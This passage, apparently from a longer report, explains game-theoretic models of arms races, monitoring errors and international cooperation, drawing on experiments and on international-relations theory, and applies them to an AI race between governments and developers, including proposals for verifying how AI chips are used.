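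For example, suppose d is 10, μ is 0.4, and c is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 8. A government whose cost c is below 0.4 will build regardless of what the other does, and the chance of facing such a government is 5%. Every other government would prefer that neither side built.

A government that expects the other to build with probability q is better off building if its own cost is below 10q + 0.4(1 − q). When q is 5%, governments with costs up to 0.88, or 11% of the possible types, will build as a precaution. But every government can work this out, so they raise q to 11%, which makes building worthwhile at costs up to 1.46. The share of types that build rises from 11% to 18%, then to 27%, 37%, 50%, 65%, 82% and finally 100%. An arms race is the only equilibrium, even though no government has reasoned badly and 95% of the types would have been content without one.

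Whether the chain runs all the way depends on how costs are distributed. Baliga and Sjöström prove that it does if F(c) × d ≥ c for every possible cost c, where F(c) is the share of types with a cost of c or less. This condition means that at each step, the risk from types already building is enough to make the next type build too. If 5% of governments were committed and nearly all the rest had costs between 4 and 8, the chain would stop almost at once, because avoiding a 5% chance of losing 10 isn't worth a cost of 4. The fear spreads because each side is uncertain about the other's motives, so it also fails to spread if one side's cost is publicly known to be high and committed types are rare enough.

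Talk can nearly undo the result if committed types are rare enough. This is surprising because every type, however aggressive, wants its rival to stay unarmed and so has reason to sound friendly. Baliga and Sjöström found an equilibrium in which messages still carry information. Governments whose costs of building are low, but not low enough to commit them to it, send a hawkish message. The peaceful majority and the most aggressive types both send a dovish one. If both messages are hawkish, neither side builds. If only one is hawkish, both sides build. If both are dovish, only the most aggressive types build. The hawkish senders accept more arms races in return for knowing what the other side will do. Because they identify themselves, two peaceful governments that exchange dovish messages face so little risk that they can trust each other.

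A peaceful government occasionally trusts a rival it shouldn't. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of the 1935 naval accord, in which Hitler agreed to limit the German fleet to 35% of the British one without intending to comply.

Their model is a stag hunt played once, and they say that talk won't help if striking first brings so large an advantage that both sides want to do it whatever the other does. The mechanism also applies to repeated rivalry when δ is above the equilibrium threshold, because the choice between grim trigger and permanent defection is then a stag hunt too. *The strategy and technology of conflict* (2020) adds that one side's aggression encourages the other's only if moving first brings a large advantage and conflict does little damage. Otherwise, aggression by one side tends to make the other back down. Two governments that believe in a decisive AI advantage would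 probably meet the first condition, but it is less clear that they would meet the second if they also expect a race to be dangerous for both.

### When the two sides judge the situation slightly differently

Fear can undo cooperation even when neither side suspects that the other is committed to attacking. In *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008) model two armed groups that choose between peace and a surprise attack in every round, where any attack ends the peace for good. They separate two motives for attacking. The predatory motive is the gain from attacking a group that would have stayed peaceful. The preemptive motive is the loss a group avoids by fighting from the start instead of being caught unprepared.

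If both groups know exactly what peace is worth, whether peace is possible depends only on the predatory motive. Chassang and Padro i Miquel then suppose that each group estimates this value with a small private error. A group whose estimate is right on the border between peace and attack can't tell whether its opponent's estimate is slightly higher or slightly lower, so it has to assume a roughly even chance of being attacked. Groups with slightly higher estimates know this and become warier of keeping the peace, which makes groups with still higher estimates warier too. However small the errors are, peace survives only if the predatory and preemptive motives add up to less than zero.

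With grim-trigger payoffs, this condition is the risk-dominance threshold. At a δ of 0.55, a player in the running example loses 0.44 points by attacking a peaceful opponent, which would be enough to keep the peace if both sides had perfect information. Without perfect information, the peace fails because the preemptive motive is worth 1 point, more than that loss. The definition of risk dominance gave no reason for assuming even odds that the rival will attack. This result provides one, without requiring either player to start with that belief.

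Two sides above the threshold may still fail to cooperate. Chassang (2010), in *Fear of Miscoordination and the Robustness of Cooperation in Dynamic Global Games*, found that private information narrows the range of equilibria in games of this kind but still leaves more than one. In the model of armed groups, attacking at once is always an equilibrium.

The preemptive motive changes some familiar conclusions about deterrence. More weapons on both sides make attacking a peaceful opponent less attractive, but they also make it worse to be caught unprepared. Chassang and Padro i Miquel find that extremely destructive weapons tend to keep the peace, while moderately destructive ones may upset it. Unequal strength can also help keep the peace, because the stronger side has little to fear and the weaker side has little to gain from striking first, as long as the weaker side keeps enough arms to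 make attacking it unattractive. This partly supports both views about the American lead in AI described earlier, since a confident leader has less reason to act out of fear but more reason to press its advantage.

Their results also suggest that outsiders can make restraint safer by promising to step in and limit the damage to the victim of a surprise attack. This promise weakens deterrence, but it also raises S and reduces the need to strike first. In their model the second effect can be larger, even if help arrives late.

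A government that instead tries to calm its rival by building a record of restraint may not succeed. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024), a theoretical paper, shows that when the players' actions affect the chance of the game ending for good, a reputation can be useless even to a patient player whose every move is visible, though under certain conditions it keeps its full value.

### From students to governments

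The students in New York earned $25.95 on average and those in Potsdam earned €14.83. The worst result in any round was a low number of points, and every student went home with money. Researchers cannot ethically give people an S that amounts to ruin, so the data don't cover the cases that matter most for AI. In the experiments, people responded to S even when the equilibrium threshold gave them no reason to, and the theory implies that the response should be stronger when the loss is larger. We can only guess how much stronger it would be for a cabinet with advisers and intelligence reports.

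Unlike governments, the students also knew every payoff, including the other player's, and the exact chance of another round. Two governments in an AI race would disagree about the values of T and S, and each would have to guess what the other believes about them. The models of fear predict that cooperation is most likely to fail under these conditions, which suggests that laboratory rates, if anything, overstate how often governments would cooperate.

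The students also had dozens of attempts at the game. For payoffs used in an early experiment, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising the chance of another round from about 10% to 90% increases cooperation by 13 percentage points in a player's first game and by 61 points in the fifteenth. Governments have decades of experience with arms control but none with a race to build a technology that might decide their rivalry, so they may behave more like players in their first game than in their fifteenth.

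Early luck also had lasting effects. A student whose last partner had opened by cooperating was 12 percentage points more likely to open that way with the next partner. Dal Bó and Fréchette think that when beliefs start near the edge of the basin of attraction, a few chance encounters could greatly change long-run behaviour.

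## When a rival's moves are seen late or wrongly

The students in the experiments above always saw exactly what the other player had done, but governments seldom see a rival's moves that clearly. They may notice a move months late, misread it or miss it altogether. Game theorists call these problems imperfect monitoring. Under tit-for-tat, a single misreading is enough to end steady cooperation.

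Suppose two tit-for-tat players, A and B, cooperate (C) for three rounds, but A mistakes B's cooperation in round 3 for a defection (D). Neither player makes another mistake.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A's move** | C | C | C | D | C | D | C |
| **B's move** | C | C | C | C | D | C | D |

In round 4, A retaliates for a defection that never happened. B sees an unprovoked defection and retaliates in round 5. By then A has seen B cooperate in round 4 and has gone back to cooperating, so B's retaliation looks unprovoked too. Each believes the other started it, and they are now in the alternating retaliation described earlier, averaging 2.5 points a round instead of 3.

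Only another mistake can break the pattern, and it may lead to lasting mutual defection instead of cooperation. If misreadings are equally likely in both directions, the pair eventually spends a quarter of its time in each cell of the payoff table and averages 2.25 points a round, however rare the mistakes are. Rarer mistakes only delay the first feud, which starts after about 50 rounds on average if each player misreads 1% of moves.

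### Rules that recover from mistakes

Generous tit-for-tat cooperates after the other side cooperates, but after a defection it forgives with some probability g. A higher g ends feuds sooner, though it also makes cheating cheaper. For players who care about the next round as much as this one, the most generous rate that still deters cheating is

g = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}.

The expression 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) limits g against a rival who defects once and then cooperates. That rival gains T − R now and, unless forgiven, loses R − S in the next round. The expression (R − P)/(T − P) limits g against a rival who always defects, getting T when forgiven and P otherwise. In the running example the two limits are 1/3 and 1/2, so g is the smaller value, 1/3. A misreading then causes two retaliations on average before somebody forgives. Less patient players have to forgive less often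 to deter defection. The limit on g falls to about 0.26 when δ is 0.9 and to zero when δ is 2/3, the lowest value at which ordinary tit-for-tat deters alternation.

Under contrite tit-for-tat, players keep track of who is in the wrong. A player who defects by accident cooperates while the other side retaliates, and then both return to cooperating. A government could follow this rule after one of its companies' AI agents accidentally broke into a foreign network, if it was willing to admit the accident. But the rule doesn't resolve the misreading in the table, because A thinks its retaliation was fair and B thinks it was unprovoked, so neither believes it is in the wrong.

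Win-stay, lose-shift cooperates if both sides made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012) explains that when two players use this rule, one stray defection leads to a single round of mutual defection, after which both cooperate again. The rule recovers from misread moves as well as accidental ones. However, the punishment is light. In the running example, a player who cheats gains 2 points now and loses 2 in the next round, so the rule doesn't deter anyone who discounts the future at all.

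### Punishment when nobody has cheated

Forgiveness has a limit even when both sides see the same evidence. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies a cartel whose members agree to restrict output to keep prices high. Each firm sees the market price but not the others' output. A low price could mean that a member secretly overproduced or only that demand was weak.

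Their solution is a trigger price. If the market price drops below it, every firm produces freely for a fixed period, and then they all go back to restricting output. In equilibrium nobody cheats, so weak demand causes any price war. The firms know this, but they have to fight anyway, because cheating would be safe if they stopped responding to low prices.

The running example works the same way with a shared alarm in place of the price. Suppose the alarm sounds in 10% of rounds when both sides cooperate and 60% when one defects, and that both defect for a few rounds after each alarm. At a δ of 0.9, deterring cheating takes at least four rounds of punishment. With four, the pair spends about two rounds in seven punishing each other even though nobody has cheated, and cooperation is worth about 25 points instead of 30. If each alarm led to permanent defection, cooperation would be worth about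 20.

A poor enough alarm makes cooperation impossible at that level of patience. If it sounded after only 30% of defections, even permanent punishment would not deter a player with a δ of 0.9, but it would be just enough to deter one with a δ of 0.91. *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) derives a general limit of this kind, in which the strength of players' incentives depends on both their patience and the precision of their monitoring.

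A laboratory test partly supports this theory. In *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion*, better monitoring helped players collude, but their behaviour fitted permanent price wars better than temporary ones. People may find it harder to restart cooperation on schedule than the theory assumes.

### Evidence that only one side has seen

Green and Porter's firms all watch the same price, so they know when a price war begins and ends. By contrast, a government with a worrying intelligence report about its rival usually keeps it secret, and does not know what the rival has learned about the government's own conduct. Theorists call this situation private monitoring.

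Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, explain why private evidence is hard to act on. Suppose A is certain that B is cooperating and that B would retaliate against any defection it saw. If A then gets a report that B has defected, A has to conclude that the report is wrong. Retaliating would probably start a feud, whereas B doesn't know about the report and will go on cooperating if A does nothing. So A ignores the report. But if A ignores every bad report, B can cheat safely, and A had no good reason to be certain that B was cooperating.

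If the evidence were public, B would have seen the report too. B would expect retaliation and prepare to defect as well, which would give A a reason to carry out the punishment.

Cooperation under private monitoring is still possible in theory, but players must randomise in a carefully balanced way. In one solution, each player forgives at exactly the rate that leaves the other indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so neither needs to know what the other has seen.

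The citric acid, lysine and vitamin cartels went to great lengths to let their members see each other's sales, according to research cited by Aoyagi and colleagues. A shared record like this would probably help two governments more than a similar improvement in secret intelligence, because each would know what the other knew.

### How people cope with errors

Fudenberg and colleagues tested how people respond when moves are sometimes carried out wrongly. At Harvard, 384 people played repeated games with a 7/8 chance of another round after each one. In most sessions, the computer reversed one intended move in eight. Players learned when their own move had been reversed but not when the other player's had, so they could not tell whether the other player had intended a move.

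A player who cooperated gave up some points, and the other player gained 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4 times as many, depending on the version of the game. In their last four games, players cooperated in 32% of rounds at 1.5, where permanent defection was the only equilibrium, and in 49%, 61% and 59% of rounds at 2, 2.5 and 4. The largest increase came between 1.5 and 2, where cooperation first became an equilibrium. Tit-for-tat became risk-dominant over permanent defection only at 2.5, so risk dominance predicted cooperation less well here than it had in games without errors.

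The researchers also varied the error rate in the version with the largest benefit. In the table, leniency is the share of players who kept cooperating after the other player's first defection. Forgiveness is how often a player who had been punishing the other returned to cooperation in the next round.

| Moves reversed | Cooperation in all rounds | Leniency | Forgiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 42% | 19% |
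| 1 in 16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1 in 8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

A small amount of error did not measurably reduce cooperation, apparently because people made allowances for it. Many wrote afterwards that they had treated a first defection as an accident. The higher error rate did reduce cooperation.

Players rarely used the remedies that theorists favour. When one move in eight was reversed and the benefit was largest, an estimated 7% of players used tit-for-tat and none used win-stay, lose-shift, even though win-stay, lose-shift was an equilibrium there. Lenient players mostly waited for repeated defections before retaliating, rather than forgiving at random as generous tit-for-tat does. About 20% of players used tit-for-two-tats, and others used forms of grim trigger that waited for two or three bad rounds in a row. Another 23% always defected and did worse than the cooperators, as uncooperative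 players did in every version that had a cooperative equilibrium.

Leniency can be exploited, though. A player who alternates between defecting and cooperating never triggers retaliation from tit-for-two-tats, so tit-for-two-tats was not an equilibrium in any version of the game. *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, records one successful repeat of the experiment, in 2016.

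Aoyagi and colleagues compared public and private errors. Their 206 participants at New York University played with a 90% chance of another round. In one group, players saw each other's moves correctly. In the other two, each signal about a move was wrong 10% of the time. Players in the public group saw the signals about both players' moves, while those in the private group saw only the signal about their partner's move.

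| Monitoring | Cooperation in first round | Cooperation in all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Perfect** | 65% | 46% |
| **Public, 10% error** | 73% | 58% |
| **Private, 10% error** | 61% | 46% |

These rates come from the last four games of each session. Private errors did not reduce cooperation below the level with perfect monitoring, which is surprising because theory suggests that cooperation is difficult under private errors. In both groups with errors, the most common cooperative strategies did not punish the other player after only one bad signal. Players with private signals were less willing than those with public signals to resume cooperation after punishing. Aoyagi and colleagues (2019) again concluded in the journal version that people adapt their strategies in ways that limit the damage from errors.

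People did not seem to be playing the balanced random strategy described above. If they had been, the other player's last move should have influenced them less under perfect monitoring than under noisy monitoring, but it influenced them more.

These results are encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. With the New York payoffs, cooperation could be an equilibrium under perfect monitoring with a δ of only 0.26, and the actual δ was 0.9. An earlier experiment by two of the same economists found that cooperation declined steadily as noise increased. The participants also knew the exact error rate and nobody was trying to deceive them, whereas a government does not know how often its intelligence is wrong and its rival may be trying to mislead it.

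### Stopping a dangerous race when news is slow

Seeing a rival's move late can do as much harm as seeing it wrongly. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this delay for two AI developers, and they suggest the model may also apply to countries. Each developer advances its technology at the same steady speed until it stops, after which it can't restart. Its profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either developer is still advancing, a disaster could end both developers' profits forever, and this risk can grow as the leading technology advances. Once both have stopped, the risk ends and they keep earning profits from what they have built.

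Early in the race, the extra profit from further progress is worth the risk, so each developer continues whatever its rival does. Past a crossover point, the profit is no longer worth the risk, and each would rather stop if the other stops too. If each can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes past this point in any equilibrium, because a developer that stops there knows that its rival will see it and, now racing alone, will want to stop as well.

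If a developer stops first and its rival is slow to notice, the rival's lead grows and the risk of disaster continues in the meantime. When the average delay is long enough, it is an equilibrium for both to race forever, which makes disaster certain. When detection is fast enough, both eventually stop, though each would prefer to stop second. On average they overshoot the crossover point by an amount that shrinks towards zero as detection gets faster.

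Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each developer thinks the other may be a type that will never stop. "Trust" is the probability that the rival is rational and would stop under the right conditions. They find three zones.

With low trust, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster, even if both developers are in fact rational. With intermediate trust, rational developers stop immediately in one equilibrium and never stop in another. With high trust, stopping first becomes worthwhile, so the probability that two rational developers race forever is at most (ℓ̄/ℓ)², where ℓ is the odds that the rival is rational and ℓ̄ is the value of ℓ at which high trust begins.

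In their numerical example, racing leads to disaster after one year on average, and developers discount future profits at 10% a year. If news of a stop takes two years on average to arrive, trust counts as low below about 9% and high above about 17%. These thresholds are low because racing is so dangerous in the example that even a small chance of a joint stop is worth a gamble. They are not estimates for real developers.

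### How faster detection can make things worse

In this model, as detection gets faster, early stopping can first disappear and only later return, because developers can stop in two different ways.

Two rival developers can agree to stop on the same date, but each is then tempted to continue until it has proof that the other has stopped. If detection is slow, a developer that waits for proof runs the risk of disaster for longer. Faster detection shortens the wait and reduces that risk, so continuing is more tempting and the agreement is harder to keep.

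Alternatively, one developer can stop first and rely on the other to follow. Faster detection helps here, because the rival follows sooner.

The table shows their example at a trust of about 8%, with gains measured in years of current profit and the rival assumed to be rational. A gain has to be at least 4.8 years of profit to justify the risk of stopping when the rival never will.

| Average delay | Gain from stopping on the agreed date instead of waiting for proof | Gain from stopping first instead of racing on | Result |
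|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 5.4 | 1.4 | Both can stop on an agreed date |
| 1 year | 3.1 | 3.5 | Every equilibrium is a race to disaster |
| 6 months | 1.9 | 5.1 | Stopping first is worthwhile |

Early stopping is possible when the average delay is above about 28 months or below about 7 months, but not in between. Even with a six-month delay, two rational developers at this level of trust could still race forever with a probability of up to 90%, compared with less than 1% at 50% trust.

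This is a good reason to be careful with half-measures, but the reversal requires rather special conditions. In the example, it occurs only when trust is between about 7% and 12%. Above that range, faster detection moves the developers directly from the intermediate zone to the high one.

The assumption that nobody can restart matters more, because a government that halts its training runs can resume them next year. Fudenberg and Koh note that with restarts the crossover point no longer limits the race. Threats to resume could keep the race going past that point, or they could deter rivals enough that both stop earlier. Each side would also have to keep watching its rival after the rival has stopped.

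### What rivals can see of AI development

Released models are the easiest to observe, since a rival can usually test them on the day they come out, but they show what a laboratory could do some time earlier. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to the model's system card, and released it in March 2023, so a rival that relied on public releases would have learned what it could do about seven months late. A laboratory can also keep its best model for internal use, perhaps to speed up its own research, and outsiders may then learn of it only from leaks or spies.

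A rival can spot a large data centre much earlier, while it is still under construction, but satellite images cannot show whether the building is used to train a frontier model or to answer customers' questions, so an observer might mistake one for the other. A sudden improvement in the other side's models is also hard to interpret, because it could come from a bigger training run or from better methods.

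*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes attaching a secure processor to each AI chip to produce verifiable evidence of what the chip has done. If rival blocs didn't trust a single design, each could supply its own processor, and the device would lock if the two processors' results differed. Both sides could then rely on the same evidence, which would make a private observation closer to a public one.

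The error rate would depend heavily on the kind of cheating. Aarne and Petrie suggest closely examining about one in every thousand finished devices. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, this would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. By the same formula, the chance would be over 99% for 5,000 devices and less than 10% for 100. Breaking a limit on training requires many chips, so sampling is good at detecting it. But a single compromised device may be enough to copy a powerful model out of the monitored system, and sampling would almost certainly miss that.

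A country could also bypass the system by secretly making unmonitored chips or stockpiling legal ones. To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie propose that an international body register chip factories, AI chips and data centres. They also expect intelligence agencies to look for violations, as these agencies do with nuclear weapons. They think a basic version could be in place fairly quickly, but high assurance would take longer.

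### Whether detection comes soon enough

How much delay restraint can survive depends partly on patience. If a cheat gets T in every round until the victim responds k rounds later, and P after that, the grim-trigger condition becomes

δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The right-hand side is 0.5 in the running example. A government with a δ of 0.90 a year would be deterred if its rival took up to six and a half years to respond, while one with a δ of 0.48 would be deterred only if the response came within about 11 months. By this measure, cooperation could survive a seven-month wait for a public release.

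That calculation assumes the victim can still respond effectively once it finds out. If the breach could give the cheat an irreversible lead, the victim has to detect it before it succeeds. The victim has the best chance of doing so with a secret data centre, because the cheat has to obtain chips, construct the building and find power before training can start. A forbidden training run inside a known data centre takes only months, so a rival that waited for the finished model to appear in public would be too late. Cuts to safety work, which outsiders can hardly detect, may give the cheat an advantage within weeks.

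Believing that an advantage could be decisive also makes leniency seem riskier. The students in these experiments could excuse a first defection because they could still punish the next one. A government that thinks a hidden model could settle the contest has much less reason to wait for a second bad sign. It may therefore respond to weaker evidence, and more of its responses will then be to things its rival did not do.

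## Repeated games in theories of cooperation between states

Realists, whose school dominated the study of international politics during the Cold War, expect rival states to cooperate very little. They start from anarchy, which in this field means only that no government has authority over states. Nobody rescues a state whose partner breaks an agreement, so a careful government avoids depending on partners.

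In the 1980s several political scientists used repeated games to argue that this conclusion does not follow, even if states are selfish. Axelrod made the case to a wide audience in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). His best-known historical example is the Western Front in the First World War, where enemy units that faced each other for weeks often avoided killing each other because each could retaliate the next day. These truces broke down after commanders began ordering raids. Soldiers could aim their artillery to miss, but they couldn't fake a raid, since headquarters expected prisoners or casualties as proof.

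### Three conditions for cooperation

"Cooperation under Anarchy", a 1985 special issue of the journal *World Politics*, applied the same reasoning to arms races, trade wars and debt crises. In the opening essay, *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, Oye (1985) argued that the payoff structure, the prospect of future dealings and the number of players affect whether states cooperate.

The payoffs determine whether states face a dilemma. If a government prefers open trade whatever other countries do, it needs no agreement to keep its markets open. Theorists call it Deadlock when one side prefers an open race to joint restraint, as in the case mentioned earlier. When two states are in conflict, Oye advises analysts to check for Deadlock before asking why the states missed a chance to cooperate.

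Repetition helps cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, but it can hurt cooperation in Chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and the worst result for both is a crash, which happens if both defect by refusing to swerve. A driver may refuse to swerve in one round to teach the other to swerve in later rounds. According to Oye, a credible policy of responding in kind can offset this, because it makes each driver expect more crashes if neither gives way.

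A game counts as repeated only if states expect to keep dealing with each other, which Oye thought was true of nearly everything short of global nuclear war. Each round must also leave the payoffs of later rounds roughly unchanged, a requirement he considered quite restrictive. Annual military budgets come close to meeting it, but a surprise attack by a side with a large advantage doesn't, because it changes what both sides can do afterwards. An AI race resembles the budgets if each side's models get slightly better every year, and the surprise attack if the race is for a system that could disarm the other side.

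More players make cooperation harder because there are more interests to reconcile and a greater chance that one player is impatient, badly informed or unable to control its own officials. Punishment also becomes less precise. If one of twenty prisoners confesses, the others can retaliate only by confessing too, which hurts everyone. Oye compares this with the alliances of 1914, when retaliating against one member meant retaliating against all.

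Governments can improve these conditions to some extent. They can buy defensive weapons, which reduce both their own gain from a surprise attack and their rival's fear of one. They can also divide a large exchange into small steps. Oye gives the example of selling a billion barrels of oil for 30 billion dollars, which is safer as a series of deliveries and payments because neither side ever gains much by walking away. Two AI powers could similarly renew a limit on training every few months after checking each other's conduct, but this works only if no single step is large enough to be decisive.

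### What institutions add

The United States had organised much of the economic order after the Second World War, and by the 1970s many scholars expected cooperation to decline along with American dominance. In *After Hegemony*, Keohane (1984) argued that institutions could outlast the dominance of the state that set them up, because governments would keep finding them useful. His approach became known as neoliberal institutionalism. It treats institutions as aids to reciprocity, so an organisation can matter even if it has no power to punish.

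Institutions help partly by supplying information. Agreed rules define what counts as a breach, and regular reports or inspections show who is complying. During the Cold War, for example, Western governments kept a common list of goods with military uses that none of them should sell to the Soviet Union. Oye notes that the list made it unnecessary to retaliate against a member for selling something that was not on it.

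Institutions also link issues, so that cheating on one agreement puts others at risk. Linkage does not always make cooperation easier to sustain. If two states play the running example on four identical issues and a breach on one ends cooperation on all four, a state that cheats will cheat on all four at once, so the threshold for δ stays at 0.5.

Linkage helps when cooperation is easy on one issue and hard on another. Suppose the temptation T is 5 on trade and 10 on weapons, with the other payoffs unchanged. Separately, the trade agreement requires a δ of at least 0.5 and the weapons agreement at least 0.78. If a breach of either agreement ends both, the threshold for the pair is (15 − 6)/(15 − 2), or 0.69. A government with a δ of 0.7 can then keep a weapons agreement that it would otherwise break. Linkage to trade helps little when the temptation on weapons is very large. If T on weapons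 is 100, linkage lowers the threshold only from 0.98 to 0.96.

### Fear of a partner's larger gain

Joseph Grieco replied for the realists in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988). He thought the institutionalists had concentrated on cheating and overlooked a second obstacle. A state might refuse an agreement even if it fully expected its partner to comply, because the partner would gain more and could later use that advantage against it. Joanne Gowa had raised a similar objection in a 1986 essay on Axelrod's book. Axelrod's players care only about their own scores, which is a strange assumption for states whose security depends on their relative strength.

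Grieco expressed the idea in a formula. If a state gets V from an agreement and its partner gets W, the agreement is worth

U = V − k(W − V)

to the state, where k measures how much it minds a gap in its partner's favour. He expected k to be larger between long-standing enemies than between allies, but always above zero.

Suppose mutual cooperation gives A 3 points and B 2, while mutual defection still gives each of them 1. B values mutual cooperation at 2 − k. If k is above 1, B prefers mutual defection, even though cooperation would double its own payoff. The game is then Deadlock, and no number of future rounds will lead B to cooperate.

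An equal agreement survives more easily because it creates no gap as long as both sides keep it. But concern about gaps makes exploiting the other side more attractive and being exploited worse. With the usual payoffs and a weight of k on gaps, the grim-trigger threshold becomes (2 + 5k)/(4 + 5k), which is 0.78 when k is 1 and 0.92 when k is 4.

Duncan Snidal argued in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that this concern matters much less when there are many states. Two states that refuse to cooperate with each other may stay level, but both fall behind everyone else. The table applies this to the running example, assuming each state compares itself with the average of the others.

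| Number of states | Threshold for δ when k = 1 | Threshold for δ when k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| 11 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

Adding a third state removes much of the relative-gains problem, and with eleven states the threshold is almost back to 0.5. Snidal accepted that relative gains impede cooperation between two states. This two-state case applies to much of the AI race, in which the United States and China compare themselves mainly with each other.

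### When a gain can be turned into force

Both sides of this debate were arguing about what states want, but *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) explained their disagreement through the constraints states face. The states in Powell's model want only to do well for themselves. Whether they worry about a partner's gains depends on whether the partner could profitably use force against them later. If the losses from fighting would outweigh what could be won, states can cooperate much as the institutionalists expect. If the losses would be small enough to make fighting worthwhile, states with the same preferences behave as realists expect.

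A small example (the numbers are not Powell's) shows how this works. A and B each hold assets worth 10. They can sign the agreement above, which gives A 3 and B 2, or get 1 each without it. A may then attack. The winner of a war takes both sides' assets, worth 20, and each side loses c from fighting. A would have a 50% chance of winning without the agreement, but the extra point it gains over B under the agreement raises that to 60%.

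Attacking is worth 12 − c to A, compared with the 10 it already has, so A attacks only if c is below 2. When c is 5, the agreement is safe and B should sign it. When c is 1, A would attack, and B could expect to keep 7 instead of 10. That loss of 3 points outweighs the 1 point B gains from the agreement, so B refuses to sign. B doesn't care about A's gain for its own sake, and its k is zero.

A decisive technology would make force profitable over a much wider range of costs. If the same small lead gave A a 95% chance of winning, attacking would be worth 19 − c, and only a cost above 9 would deter A. The technology might also lower c by letting A win before B could do much damage. Powell (2006) finds that large, rapid shifts in power can lead to war in several settings, including when a declining state attacks before its rival becomes too strong.

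Nuclear weapons currently make c enormous for any state that might attack the United States or China. Powell's reasoning therefore implies that either country should fear the other's lead in AI mainly if that lead could defeat or bypass nuclear retaliation, or provide some other means of coercion. If neither government believed a lead could do this, both could accept unequal gains from AI without much fear. This condition is harder to judge in models where an early advantage builds up over several rounds, because a lead that is harmless this year may later become dangerous.

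There is little evidence that fear of a rival's greater power stops states from reaching agreements. Grieco studied talks between the United States and the European Community over non-tariff trade barriers. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, points out that military danger does not seem to have been an issue in those talks. Each side bargained hard for an advantage, but that does not show it feared later threats or extortion. Fearon would count a case as a relative-gains problem only if, however the benefits were divided, at least one side would refuse because it feared what the other would do with its greater power. He regards this as a commitment problem, since the stronger side cannot bind itself to leave the weaker side alone.

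Negotiators also have an ordinary reason to care about who gets more, because a larger share for one side means a smaller share for the other. Miller (2024), in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, gives the example of a settlement in which China keeps what it holds and India gets less than it wants. Even if the settlement brings goodwill, India ends up with less than it might have had.

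### A long future and harder bargaining

States usually have to choose among many possible agreements before they can keep one, and they disagree about which is best. The repeated prisoner's dilemma leaves out this step because it contains only one kind of mutual cooperation. Fearon added the step in a model where two states first bargain over which of two agreements to adopt, then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which both are tempted to break it.

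The calculations above also apply to keeping an agreement once it is made, but unequal agreements are harder to keep because the side with the worse terms has less to lose if the agreement breaks down. Suppose mutual cooperation in the running example gives A 4 and B 2, instead of 3 each. B's threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.75. With a δ of 0.9 a year, B would be deterred only if A could respond to a breach within about 2.7 years, compared with 6.5 years under the equal agreement.

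In the bargaining stage, each state holds out in the hope that the other will accept the worse terms. Both suffer from the lack of an agreement in the meantime. Valuing the future makes holding out more attractive because better terms matter more to a state that expects to live under them for a long time and cares about those later years. A state also loses less by waiting if next year matters almost as much to it as this one.

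Fearon's formula for the average delay, if the states do not agree at once, is

(x − y) / {r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]}.

Here x and y are the values of the two agreements to the first state, and c₁ and c₂ are what each state loses per year without a deal. The discount rate r is how quickly the states discount the future, so a patient state has a low r. In his example, a state values the agreement it prefers 20% more than the other one, and r is 10% a year, which gives an average delay of one year. By the same formula, the average delay would be two years if r were 5% and five years if r were 2%.

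The delay is much longer when neither side knows how badly the other needs a deal, because a state then holds out partly to show that it can tolerate the delay. In Fearon's version with private information, the average wait is about 1/r, or roughly eleven years when r is 10%. But these results assume that the states cannot agree on intermediate terms. When they can make any offer and have full information about each other, standard models predict immediate agreement. With private information, there is no clear prediction, and long delays remain possible.

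Some laboratory evidence supports the idea that a longer future can make things worse. The political scientist Dustin Tingley studied people dividing a resource while their bargaining strength changed, and found that more expected rounds led to more wasteful outcomes. He contrasts this with the usual finding from prisoner's dilemma experiments. A side that expects to be weaker later has a reason to fight now, and that reason grows with the weight it puts on the future.

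Two governments negotiating a lasting limit on AI would each have good reason to hold out for better terms. A cap on computing power set at today's levels might preserve an American lead, while a higher cap might give China room to catch up. If they expected the limit to matter only briefly, they would have less reason to argue about its terms, but also less reason to comply with it.

Fearon's model also affects how to read the history of negotiations, because governments that expect any agreement to fail have no reason to bargain seriously. They may discuss how to monitor one, sign something vague for political reasons, or not negotiate at all. Historians who study serious negotiations therefore mostly see cases in which both sides thought an agreement could be enforced. Robert Putnam and Nicholas Bayne, whom Fearon quotes, found little sign that fear of cheating had hampered the 1978 Bonn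 economic summit, but if that fear had been strong, the summit might never have produced serious bargaining.

The American and Chinese statements of 2026, which promise a dialogue and an incident channel but set no limits, look like the vague agreements Fearon describes. But two governments that preferred to race could have issued the same statements, so the wording can't show whether enforcement problems kept them from agreeing to limits.

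### Tacit bargaining in arms races

George Downs, David Rocke and Randolph Siverson wrote the special issue's study of arms races. They examined nineteenth- and twentieth-century races that had not ended in war, and asked when a state could slow one by acting alone, by tacit bargaining or by formal negotiation. They also ran a simple simulation to test how well tit-for-tat works when states misread each other's moves or cannot fully control their own.

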